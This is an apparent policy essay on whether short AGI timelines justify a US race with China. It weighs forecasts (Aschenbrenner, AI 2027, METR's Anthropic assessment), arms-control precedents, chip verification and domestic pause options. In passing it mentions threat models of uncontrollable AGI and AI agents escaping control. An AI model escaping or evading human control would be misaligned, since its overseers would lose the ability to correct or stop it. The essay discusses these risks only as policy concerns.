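A reader of the essay asked Tegmark what would make him give up on cooperation and support the entente strategy. The reader thought that if there were strong evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI as fast as possible and had much worse safety plans than the United States, the only U.S. options would be to try to reach AGI first or hope that China changed course. The reader didn't think such evidence existed yet, and suspected many people had an incentive to claim it did.

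Tegmark replied that the question assumed the two countries would hold back only because of an agreement. He expects each to hold back out of self-interest, since neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party wants a domestic company to build something that would take away its power. Once both had prevented uncontrollable AGI at home, they would have a shared reason to prevent it elsewhere. He thinks they haven't acted because their leaders don't yet understand the danger, and he blames a well-funded disinformation campaign like those that once defended tobacco and leaded petrol.

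If Tegmark is right, the claim that there is no time for a treaty is much weaker, because two governments can each pass a law without negotiating. But each would probably still want to know that the other was enforcing its law. Tegmark also didn't explain what the United States should do in the hardest case, where China's leaders might understand the danger and race anyway because they believe their own engineers could control the result. His answer also relies on persuasion, which takes time, and if AGI is two years away, both leaderships have to change their minds before then.

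Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was relatively sceptical of cooperation with China but thought the United States should try it, and that treaties might make things 10% safer. In February 2025 he didn't think the arguments were nearly strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause, but he said a truly convincing demonstration that AI was an imminent danger to civilization might change that. He expected to learn a lot over the next year to year and a half, and told people who wanted a pause that their first task should be to produce the evidence.

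Both men think proof of danger could stop the race, but they disagree about how strong the case already is. The date matters to their disagreement because evidence that arrives after AGI may be too late to act on.

In another post, Tegmark describes a camp within the AI safety community that considers superintelligence inevitable and concludes that its own company or country had better build it. That reasoning doesn't depend on a short timeline either, since someone who thought superintelligence was inevitable by 2060 could reach the same conclusion.

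### A Manhattan Project with no date for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports to Congress on what economic ties with China mean for national security. It submitted its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* on 19 November 2024. In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the commissioners urge Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. They want the government to have the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also want the defence secretary to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

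The commissioners define AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, and add that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part is the usual meaning of AGI, but the second is closer to superintelligence, so Congress couldn't tell from this definition when the project would have succeeded.

The recommendation gives no date for AGI, and the chapter's key findings don't mention AGI at all. The commissioners base their argument on a long-term strategic competition with China, in which they think whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power in its favour. The nearest thing to a deadline is China's 2017 plan to become a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, which the commissioners don't describe as a plan to build AGI.

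The commissioners didn't argue that China was about to overtake the United States in AI either. They found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. They cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and they thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale on its own with current technology. Amodei looked at a similar gap and worried about what would happen if the United States gave up its lead by 2027. The commissioners recommended a race without saying how long they expected the lead to last.

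Their treatment of quantum technology is further evidence that they don't need a forecast. They describe quantum information science as at an early stage and uncertain to become commercially viable, yet they want the government to be involved in developing and commercializing it. They seem willing to recommend large state programmes for any technology that might give lasting power to whoever leads in it.

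So rivalry alone can lead people to recommend a national project, although this evidence has limits. The commissioners may have expected AGI soon without writing it down, and a programme to acquire AGI assumes that it is within reach. They also don't mention loss of control in the recommendation or the findings, so their text doesn't show that someone who takes the catastrophic risk as seriously as Aschenbrenner would call for a race without a short timeline.

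The commissioners' reasoning would still hold if AGI arrived ten years later, since they describe the competition as lasting far into the century. A DX rating might be harder to justify, because it could put AI ahead of other military orders for a decade before AGI. Congress might reasonably ask for a forecast before agreeing to that. The date also affects how a project could be built. Gladstone AI, a consultancy, warned in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that moving the supply chains for AI data centres to the United States would take years that the country may not have.

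### Deterrence instead of a crash project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take the contest with China as seriously as Aschenbrenner does but oppose his remedy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe the AI powers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy. They accept competition as such, and want states to use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

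A companion commentary, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, calls an American AI Manhattan Project ill-advised. A state that hurries to get ahead may lose control of its AI, which would endanger every other state. If it keeps control, it threatens its rivals' survival. Either way, the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the view that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. If so, China might attack before Aschenbrenner's deal was on offer.

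The strength of this argument depends on how much power superintelligence would bring. The commentary calls overcoming nuclear deterrence "a high bar", though it lists possible weapons that might do so. If superintelligence can't overcome nuclear deterrence, China has less reason to sabotage an American project, but the United States also has less to gain from one.

The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* contains no year. It describes superintelligence as something AI researchers now anticipate, and presents the strategy as one for "the years ahead". The order of events matters more to deterrence than the date does, because a rival has to notice the bid for dominance, decide that it is dangerous and act before it succeeds. If getting from AGI to superintelligence takes two years, the rival may have time for all three. If it takes a month, the rival would have to threaten projects much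 earlier, before anyone knew whether they would work, and could easily attack over a false alarm. Moving the whole sequence from 2027 to 2037 wouldn't change how much time the rival has to respond.

A delay could still weaken deterrence in other ways, since ten more years might let states bury or scatter their data centres, making sabotage harder. States could also use the time to make deterrence safer, since Hendrycks and Khoja think it needs stabilizing measures to work well. A short timeline is therefore a problem for their strategy too, because states may have an incentive to sabotage before the measures meant to restrain them are in place. But a short timeline gives Hendrycks and Khoja no reason to prefer a crash project, which they expect to provoke sabotage.

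### The texts compared

The last column is an inference from each writer's own reasoning, since none of these arguments includes a ten-year delay as a test case.

| Text | Date | Prescription | Effect of a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | As early as 2026, possibly much later | Democracies gain a lead, then offer rivals terms | The aim survives, but the advice to scale quickly is weaker |
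| Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | Most likely 2026 or 2027 | Strict controls on chip exports to China | Mostly fails, because China may have competitive chips by then |
| Tegmark | AGI is getting closer; the argument needs no year | Each country prevents uncontrollable AGI at home, then both coordinate | Survives unless researchers learn to control AGI in the meantime |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | None for AGI | A national project to race to AGI | Survives, though the cost is harder to justify |
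| Hendrycks and colleagues | No year in the abstract | Deterrence through the threat of sabotage, and no crash project | Survives while data centres remain easy to sabotage |

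## The forecast of AGI around 2027 and its record so far

Amodei's case for chip controls depends on powerful AI arriving within a few years, and so does the claim that there is no time to agree on a halt. Aschenbrenner published the reasoning behind his forecast of AGI around 2027, so readers can check each step and compare it with what has happened since June 2024.

### How Aschenbrenner reached 2027

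In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he measures progress in factors of ten. He counts growth in the computing power that developers use to train a model, and he counts better algorithms on the same scale. A method that gives the same performance with a tenth of the computing is worth one factor of ten, just as ten times as many chips would be. He calls the combined quantity effective compute. Aschenbrenner estimates how much it grew between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and how much more it would grow by the end of 2027:

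| Factors of ten | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 (best guess 2) |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 (best guess 5) |

Five factors of ten is a 100,000-fold increase. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab in 2027 could repeat the training in about a minute. Aschenbrenner expected models to advance from the level of a bright high-school student to that of an expert, a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

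His own trends don't quite add up to five, however. He puts computing power and algorithms at about half a factor of ten a year each, so four years bring:

4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 factors of ten

At the trend rates, the fifth factor arrives at the end of 2028, so one of the two has to beat its trend for it to arrive by 2027. He thought a training cluster costing more than $100 billion was plausible, which would supply the extra factor, and he mentioned a rumour that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning one.

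Aschenbrenner also expects gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He can't measure these gains on the same scale as the others, so he leaves them out of his sum. His best evidence for them comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On METR's tests of agents, a GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later training and better tools raised that to nearly 40%. He expects that by 2027 models will learn the context of a job as a new employee does, operate a computer, and work alone on a problem for weeks.

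The sum is a forecast of effective compute, but it doesn't show how much AGI requires. Aschenbrenner bases that estimate on a comparison of models with schoolchildren, which he admits is "difficult and flawed". He also saw a very real chance that progress would stall because the labs were running out of text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and one large collection of web pages held only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed.

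His argument for AGI this decade is stronger than his argument for 2027. Since nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, he spreads his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute instead of over years. Moore's law, the old trend in chip performance, brought 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude in a decade. He expected about ten in the 2020s, and slower growth in the 2030s. If AGI needs no more than that, it comes by the early 2030s. He wrote that people could reasonably disagree about the median date, but that the most likely year was later in the 2020s.

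### The objections of 2024

Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner had given too little attention to several obstacles. He didn't think any of them was permanent, but he thought together they made AGI by 2027 doubtful.

Kannegieter's objection about reasoning has held up worst. He held that language models match patterns and can't reason through unfamiliar problems. He cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the original version. Kannegieter also noted that GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten sums right once the numbers had five digits. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have since proved the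 Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic has cut the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The argument for racing depends only on whether models can do the work, even if people doubt that they understand it.

Kannegieter also doubted that tools and prompting techniques would turn chatbots into useful workers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

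His worry about data is harder to settle. He cited an estimate that good public training text could run out around 2028, which is still ahead. So far the shortage hasn't stopped progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews four sources of improvement he identified in 2025, including training on more text and letting models think for longer, and finds that all four are still working. But much of what experts know has never been written down, as Kannegieter pointed out, so models can't train on it.

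The objection about reliability still has some force. Kannegieter argued that a research agent that sometimes invents facts and then builds on them would soon be useless. Models still make basic logical mistakes and give wrong answers confidently, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, lists consistency, memory and learning from new experience among the unsolved problems. He has nevertheless shortened his forecast. In December 2025 he thought AGI might be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. He has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments take the subject seriously.

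### *AI 2027* and its authors' revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a detailed story of the coming years, *AI 2027*. They wrote it one period at a time, then discarded that draft and wrote it again. They drew on extrapolated trends, war games, comments from experts and experience at OpenAI, where Kokotajlo had worked. In the story, AI takes over coding and then AI research at a fictional American company, OpenBrain.

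The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about the forecast. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. A long tail of late dates can make a forecast's median later than its most likely year. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Eli Lifland, another author, had a median of 2030 for an AI that codes better than any human.

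The authors now work together at the AI Futures Project and compare the story with events. In April 2026 they judged that reality was moving about 65% as fast as the story. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the figure at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They thought the story was right about some things in China. It has the best Chinese models six months behind OpenBrain's, and they measured a gap of about seven months. But they saw no sign of the part that most resembles Aschenbrenner's race, in which the Chinese state merges its AI companies into a single effort in mid-2026.

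Their forecasts have moved in both directions. The main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April they moved them to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because of METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task would take a person. Kokotajlo had thought the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it was doubling every four.

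Converting a horizon into a date takes a good deal of judgement. In the same update, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

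The group therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20:

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The date moves to November 2027 if the doubling time is 3.5 months, and to spring 2030 if uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value. A third method, based on the revenue of the leading AI company, gave a similar date to the other two, and this agreement gave Kokotajlo some confidence. But the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

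### What the measurements of late 2026 show

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since changed these forecasters' views more than any other evidence. METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They used the company's combined index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

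On those figures, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. This is close to the first stage of Aschenbrenner's slower scenario, in which AI makes research 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027. The match is approximate because he described the speed of research and METR measured benchmark scores.

METR's estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that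 METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. A doubling of Anthropic's pace is plausible, but METR hasn't shown that it has happened or that it will last.

Anthropic's own figures for how much AI speeds up its work vary widely. In informal polls, staff with access to its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave this very little weight because respondents put little effort into their answers and because faster employees don't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Anthropic's published estimate for its Haiku 5.5 model was a 1.7-times acceleration, excluding the newest unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research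 but thought it hard to tell by how much. People still direct the work, and AI mostly assists them.

METR was also more concerned than Anthropic about the company's July models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but says they may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic set as an early warning. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the later assessment as showing that Anthropic has passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

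OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and describes its progress as strong. According to *2027*, a post on The Random Archivist's personal blog, in November OpenAI rated its new model, Astra 6.2, "High" for AI self-improvement.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about how their staff use AI. Models can complete only much shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than the tests. The horizon at 80% reliability for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam attributes the gap to the tests, which favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

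Naam and METR could both be right. The speed-up METR reported comes mostly from well-defined tasks, and Naam's evidence concerns the rest of a researcher's job. An AI that replaces researchers has to do both kinds of work, so progress on benchmarks probably makes such an AI look closer than it is. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this.

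Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to the METR assessment on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that, if METR is right, AI's acceleration of research is now five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. His forecast moved three years largely because of one heavily redacted report, so it could easily move again. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also thinks the danger is close, but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

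Recent experience is a reason not to dismiss them, though. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. What the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

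### Which event the date refers to

These forecasts concern several different events. The AI Futures Project separates them more carefully than most:

| Event | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland), as of April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, as of November 2026 |
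| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, as of November 2026 |
| Superintelligence | Far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task | About 50% by 2029 (Kokotajlo), as of October 2026 |

The last figure comes from *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, and predates the November update. The table combines forecasts made at different times, so the automated coder seems to arrive after the AI researcher, though it should come first.

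Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that could fully do his job or his friends' jobs, including AI research. That is closest to the superhuman AI researcher, although he expected the same systems to handle nearly all work that people can do remotely. Top-expert-dominating AI is a slightly higher bar than AGI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses 1.5 years as an illustrative gap between an automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI at full speed, and superintelligence would come later still.

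The race argument depends on the last row. An automated coder might make a company rich and speed up its research, but the decisive advantage Aschenbrenner describes comes from superintelligence and the weapons it could design. Automated coding matters to the race because it may mark the start of the intelligence explosion, but a prediction that it will arrive in 2027 is not a prediction that one state could overpower the others that year.

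### What a policymaker could have believed, then and now

In 2024 a policymaker could reasonably have believed that AGI might arrive at any time from 2027 to well after 2060. Aschenbrenner had shown that 2027 was possible if trends held and five more factors of ten were enough. AI researchers gave much later dates in surveys, and the figures Kannegieter cited include a median of 2060 for the automation of work like AI research. 2027 was a serious possibility near the early end of the range, but nobody had good enough evidence to treat it as the expected date.

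By late 2026 the range of plausible arrival dates for a superhuman AI researcher has narrowed and moved closer, and it now runs from 2027 to the mid-2030s. A chance of a third to a half for 2027 is defensible, but the later dates are still possible. In August Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by the start of 2030 and 80% by the start of 2035. He has since shortened his forecast, but Naam's data are a reason not to shorten it too far.

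A reasonable range for the arrival of superintelligence, the event that matters most to the race, runs from 2027 into the late 2030s or beyond, with a substantial chance before 2030. The early dates assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows, a condition the AI Futures Project has attached to all its forecasts since August. They are estimates of how soon superintelligence could come if nobody intervenes, so they can't show that governments would be unable to delay it.

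## Whether a halt or a national project could be ready in time

Premise 5 of Aschenbrenner's argument is that governments can't agree on a halt and verify it before superintelligence arrives. Testing this premise requires assuming an arrival date, and forecasts made in late 2026 allow many. Some forecasters expect AI systems to be better than any human researcher by the end of 2027, which is about 13 months from December 2026. The end of 2029 is three years away. When Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, the end of 2027 was 42 months away. A national project would have to be ready by the same dates.

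For a halt between countries, leaders have to decide that they want one, and their negotiators have to settle the terms. Each side then needs a way to check that the other is complying and a way to respond to violations. These stages can overlap, and governments have sometimes skipped one to save time.

### How long nuclear agreements took

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) is the closest precedent. The months in brackets are counted from the start of talks, or from the event named in the second column.

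| Agreement | Talks began | Begun or signed | In force | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing moratorium | American offer, August 1958 | November 1958 (2 months) | No treaty | Its own instruments |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 (57 months) | October 1963 | Its own instruments |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | First American draft, August 1965 | July 1968 (35 months) | March 1970 | International inspectors |
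| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 (30 months) | October 1972 | Its own satellites |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 (11 months) | February 2011 | Satellites, exchanges of data and on-site inspections |

The quickest of these was an informal moratorium on nuclear tests. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend US tests for a year from the opening of talks on 31 October, provided the Soviet Union stopped too. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped, without either government signing anything. Each could detect large explosions abroad with its own instruments, and both had just finished big series of tests, so they lost little by pausing. The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union began a new series on 1 September 1961 that it had prepared in secret. Aschenbrenner fears this kind of breakout, although the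 United States was testing again within two weeks and hadn't fallen decisively behind.

The talks that opened with the moratorium took nearly five years to produce the Partial Test Ban Treaty. They stalled over underground tests, which are hard to distinguish from small earthquakes at a distance. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered no more than three. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections, and they finished the text in 11 days. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had also given both leaders a reason to want an agreement.

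SALT I, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences, was similarly limited to what the two sides could already check. Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads inside a missile, so the negotiators didn't limit warheads, and both countries went on to add thousands. New START limited warheads and allowed inspections, and took only 11 months to negotiate, but it replaced a 1991 treaty that had taken nine years. Its negotiators could start from that treaty's definitions, and the two governments had long experience of inspecting each other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, had to satisfy dozens of governments.

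Had governments begun in June 2024, they could have signed and ratified an agreement as slow as SALT I before the end of 2027. So Aschenbrenner's date didn't rule out a treaty when he gave it. It came closer to doing so when combined with his prediction that Washington would become alarmed only in 2026 or 2027. Of the precedents, only the moratorium and the negotiation of New START, without its ratification, were quick enough to be completed between December 2026 and the end of 2027. If superintelligence comes at the end of 2029 instead, there would also be time for an agreement as slow as SALT I.

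The table makes diplomacy look better than it is, because it includes only agreements that governments reached. The 1958 talks were meant to produce a ban on all nuclear tests, but that ban wasn't ready for signature until 1996 and has never come into force. An AI halt would also have no earlier treaty to copy, unlike New START. The shortcut taken in 1963, leaving underground tests out of the treaty, would work less well for AI. The 1963 treaty still stopped the fallout that had alarmed the public, but an AI halt that covered only large new data centres would leave developers free to improve their algorithms in the old ones.

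### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after their presidents had agreed to them. The talks produced no commitments. Two years later, around the time of Donald Trump's state visit in May 2026, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). The Next Web reported that officials left the summit with no schedule, working group or signed text.

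The first round came four months later, as part of the regular trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the two sides. now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong news report, describes an interview in which Bessent said he hoped the two sides would start working on protocols to give both governments a common understanding of the main dangers. He named AI agents that escape control and non-state groups that use AI for cyberattacks.

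On 25 and 26 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The two texts match closely except for the subject of the talks, which is "super intelligence" in the American one and AI in the Chinese one. The White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

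Bessent gave more detail about the plans on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit contains the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.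 The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the second round in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). If the officials kept to that date, they held two rounds in about ten weeks.

So two rival countries can start talking about AI within months, even during a trade dispute, which is some evidence against the claim that there is no time to negotiate anything. But nothing they have agreed limits how fast either country may develop AI. An incident channel helps prevent a misunderstanding after an accident. The two governments could extend a shared way of testing models into a shared rule about which models may be trained, but they have announced no plan to do so.

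The political decision is still missing. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. He has since declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports. The same report quotes a member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In 1958 the American and Soviet leaders both already wanted nuclear tests to stop, and even so, the halt came more than four years after India's first public appeal for a standstill in April 1954. The history of arms control gives no typical length for this stage, which can end in a week if something frightens decision-makers or go on indefinitely.

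Other disputes can interrupt the talks. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed the start of SALT by more than a year. On 30 November 2026 the American government warned companies that doing business in China had become riskier, and China accused it of smearing the country, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. On 4 December China's foreign ministry complained that American export controls were creating a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Trump and Xi still expect to meet in Miami later in December.

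### How far checks on AI computing have come

A halt on training would require inspectors to know where the advanced chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone has hidden others. The tools for answering these questions are at very different stages of development.

Locating a chip is the easiest. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

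maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A government that wanted location checks on new chips could have them fairly soon. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. A response from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. By December 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that uses such delays. A May 2025 proposal by Senator Tom Cotton would make location checks compulsory for exported chips within six months of becoming law.

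The chips already sold are harder to trace. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips, according to Gulf News. A location check also wouldn't reveal who is using a chip that is where it's supposed to be. According to WPXI, Chinese companies have rented time in data centres in Southeast Asia to train models on Nvidia chips they weren't allowed to buy.

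Inspectors need access to a data centre to find out what its chips are doing. Satellites can spot large data centres, and the power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips they could run, but satellite images can't show whether those chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check on large-scale AI work without exposing each other's secrets. Some use security features inside the chips, some use separate devices attached to them, and the rest rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology.

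The AI Futures Project came to a similar view in August 2026. It thinks auditors working in the companies, backed by the threat of heavy penalties, would be enough within one country. Software could also produce a cryptographic proof of what a company's computers had run, which the company would find hard to fake without physically tampering with them. A state could tamper with its machines, or interfere with equipment before anyone installed it. An agreement between states would therefore need hardware that is harder to tamper with, such as taps that record the traffic between chips, and the project thinks governments should start developing it now. The agreement would also need a way to deal with "dark compute", meaning chips that no inspector knows about.

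Inspection by people has progressed furthest in practice. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, which suggests that outsiders can start work in an AI company without years of preparation. But Anthropic had agreed to the visit and could redact the results. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept an American nonprofit on the same terms, and the AI Futures Project expects the American and Chinese governments to take longer to choose auditors together than one government would alone.

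If the two countries agreed to stop before better verification tools were ready, the AI Futures Project suggests that each might temporarily shut down most of its AI chips. This method is crude, but inspectors can check that a data centre is shut down far more easily than they can check what it is running. The cost would be enormous, because the shutdown would stop AI services for customers as well as training runs. With preparation, the countries could instead refit data centres so that their chips can serve customers but can't train models. A quick international halt therefore looks possible but expensive with the verification tools of late 2026, though either method could miss hidden chips.

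Enforcement would be untested too. In 1961 the United States responded to Soviet cheating by resuming nuclear tests, and a country could resume AI training just as easily, provided it noticed the cheating before it had fallen too far behind. But chips would keep accumulating during a halt, and if the agreement collapsed, both sides could start using them all at once. The AI Futures Project compares this stockpile to dry tinder, and *AI 2040*, its plan for an international agreement, proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. No country has accepted such an arrangement, and persuading one to put its own data centres at risk could easily take longer than agreeing to the halt.

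### Stopping American developers first

Most of these difficulties come from having to trust another state. The American government would face none of them in telling its own companies to stop or slow down, and the AI Futures Project thinks it could do so already, "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". Preparation would make the measures cheaper and more effective. The project sets out four options and would introduce them roughly in order of difficulty.

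The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to use their computing power only to run finished models for outside customers, and to leave any spare capacity idle. Companies could still work around part of this, for example by generating training data for use after the pause, and their human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The project regards the pause as a stopgap until the government can allow some training again.

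The next option replaces the pause with quotas. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, giving the company the equivalent of 10% for capability work. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much of it is both. The project would therefore make companies publish the results of everything they run under the safety quota, and most of the code, so a company that used the quota to improve its models would be sharing that research with its competitors. The safety quota would start at about 5% and rise once the rules were working.

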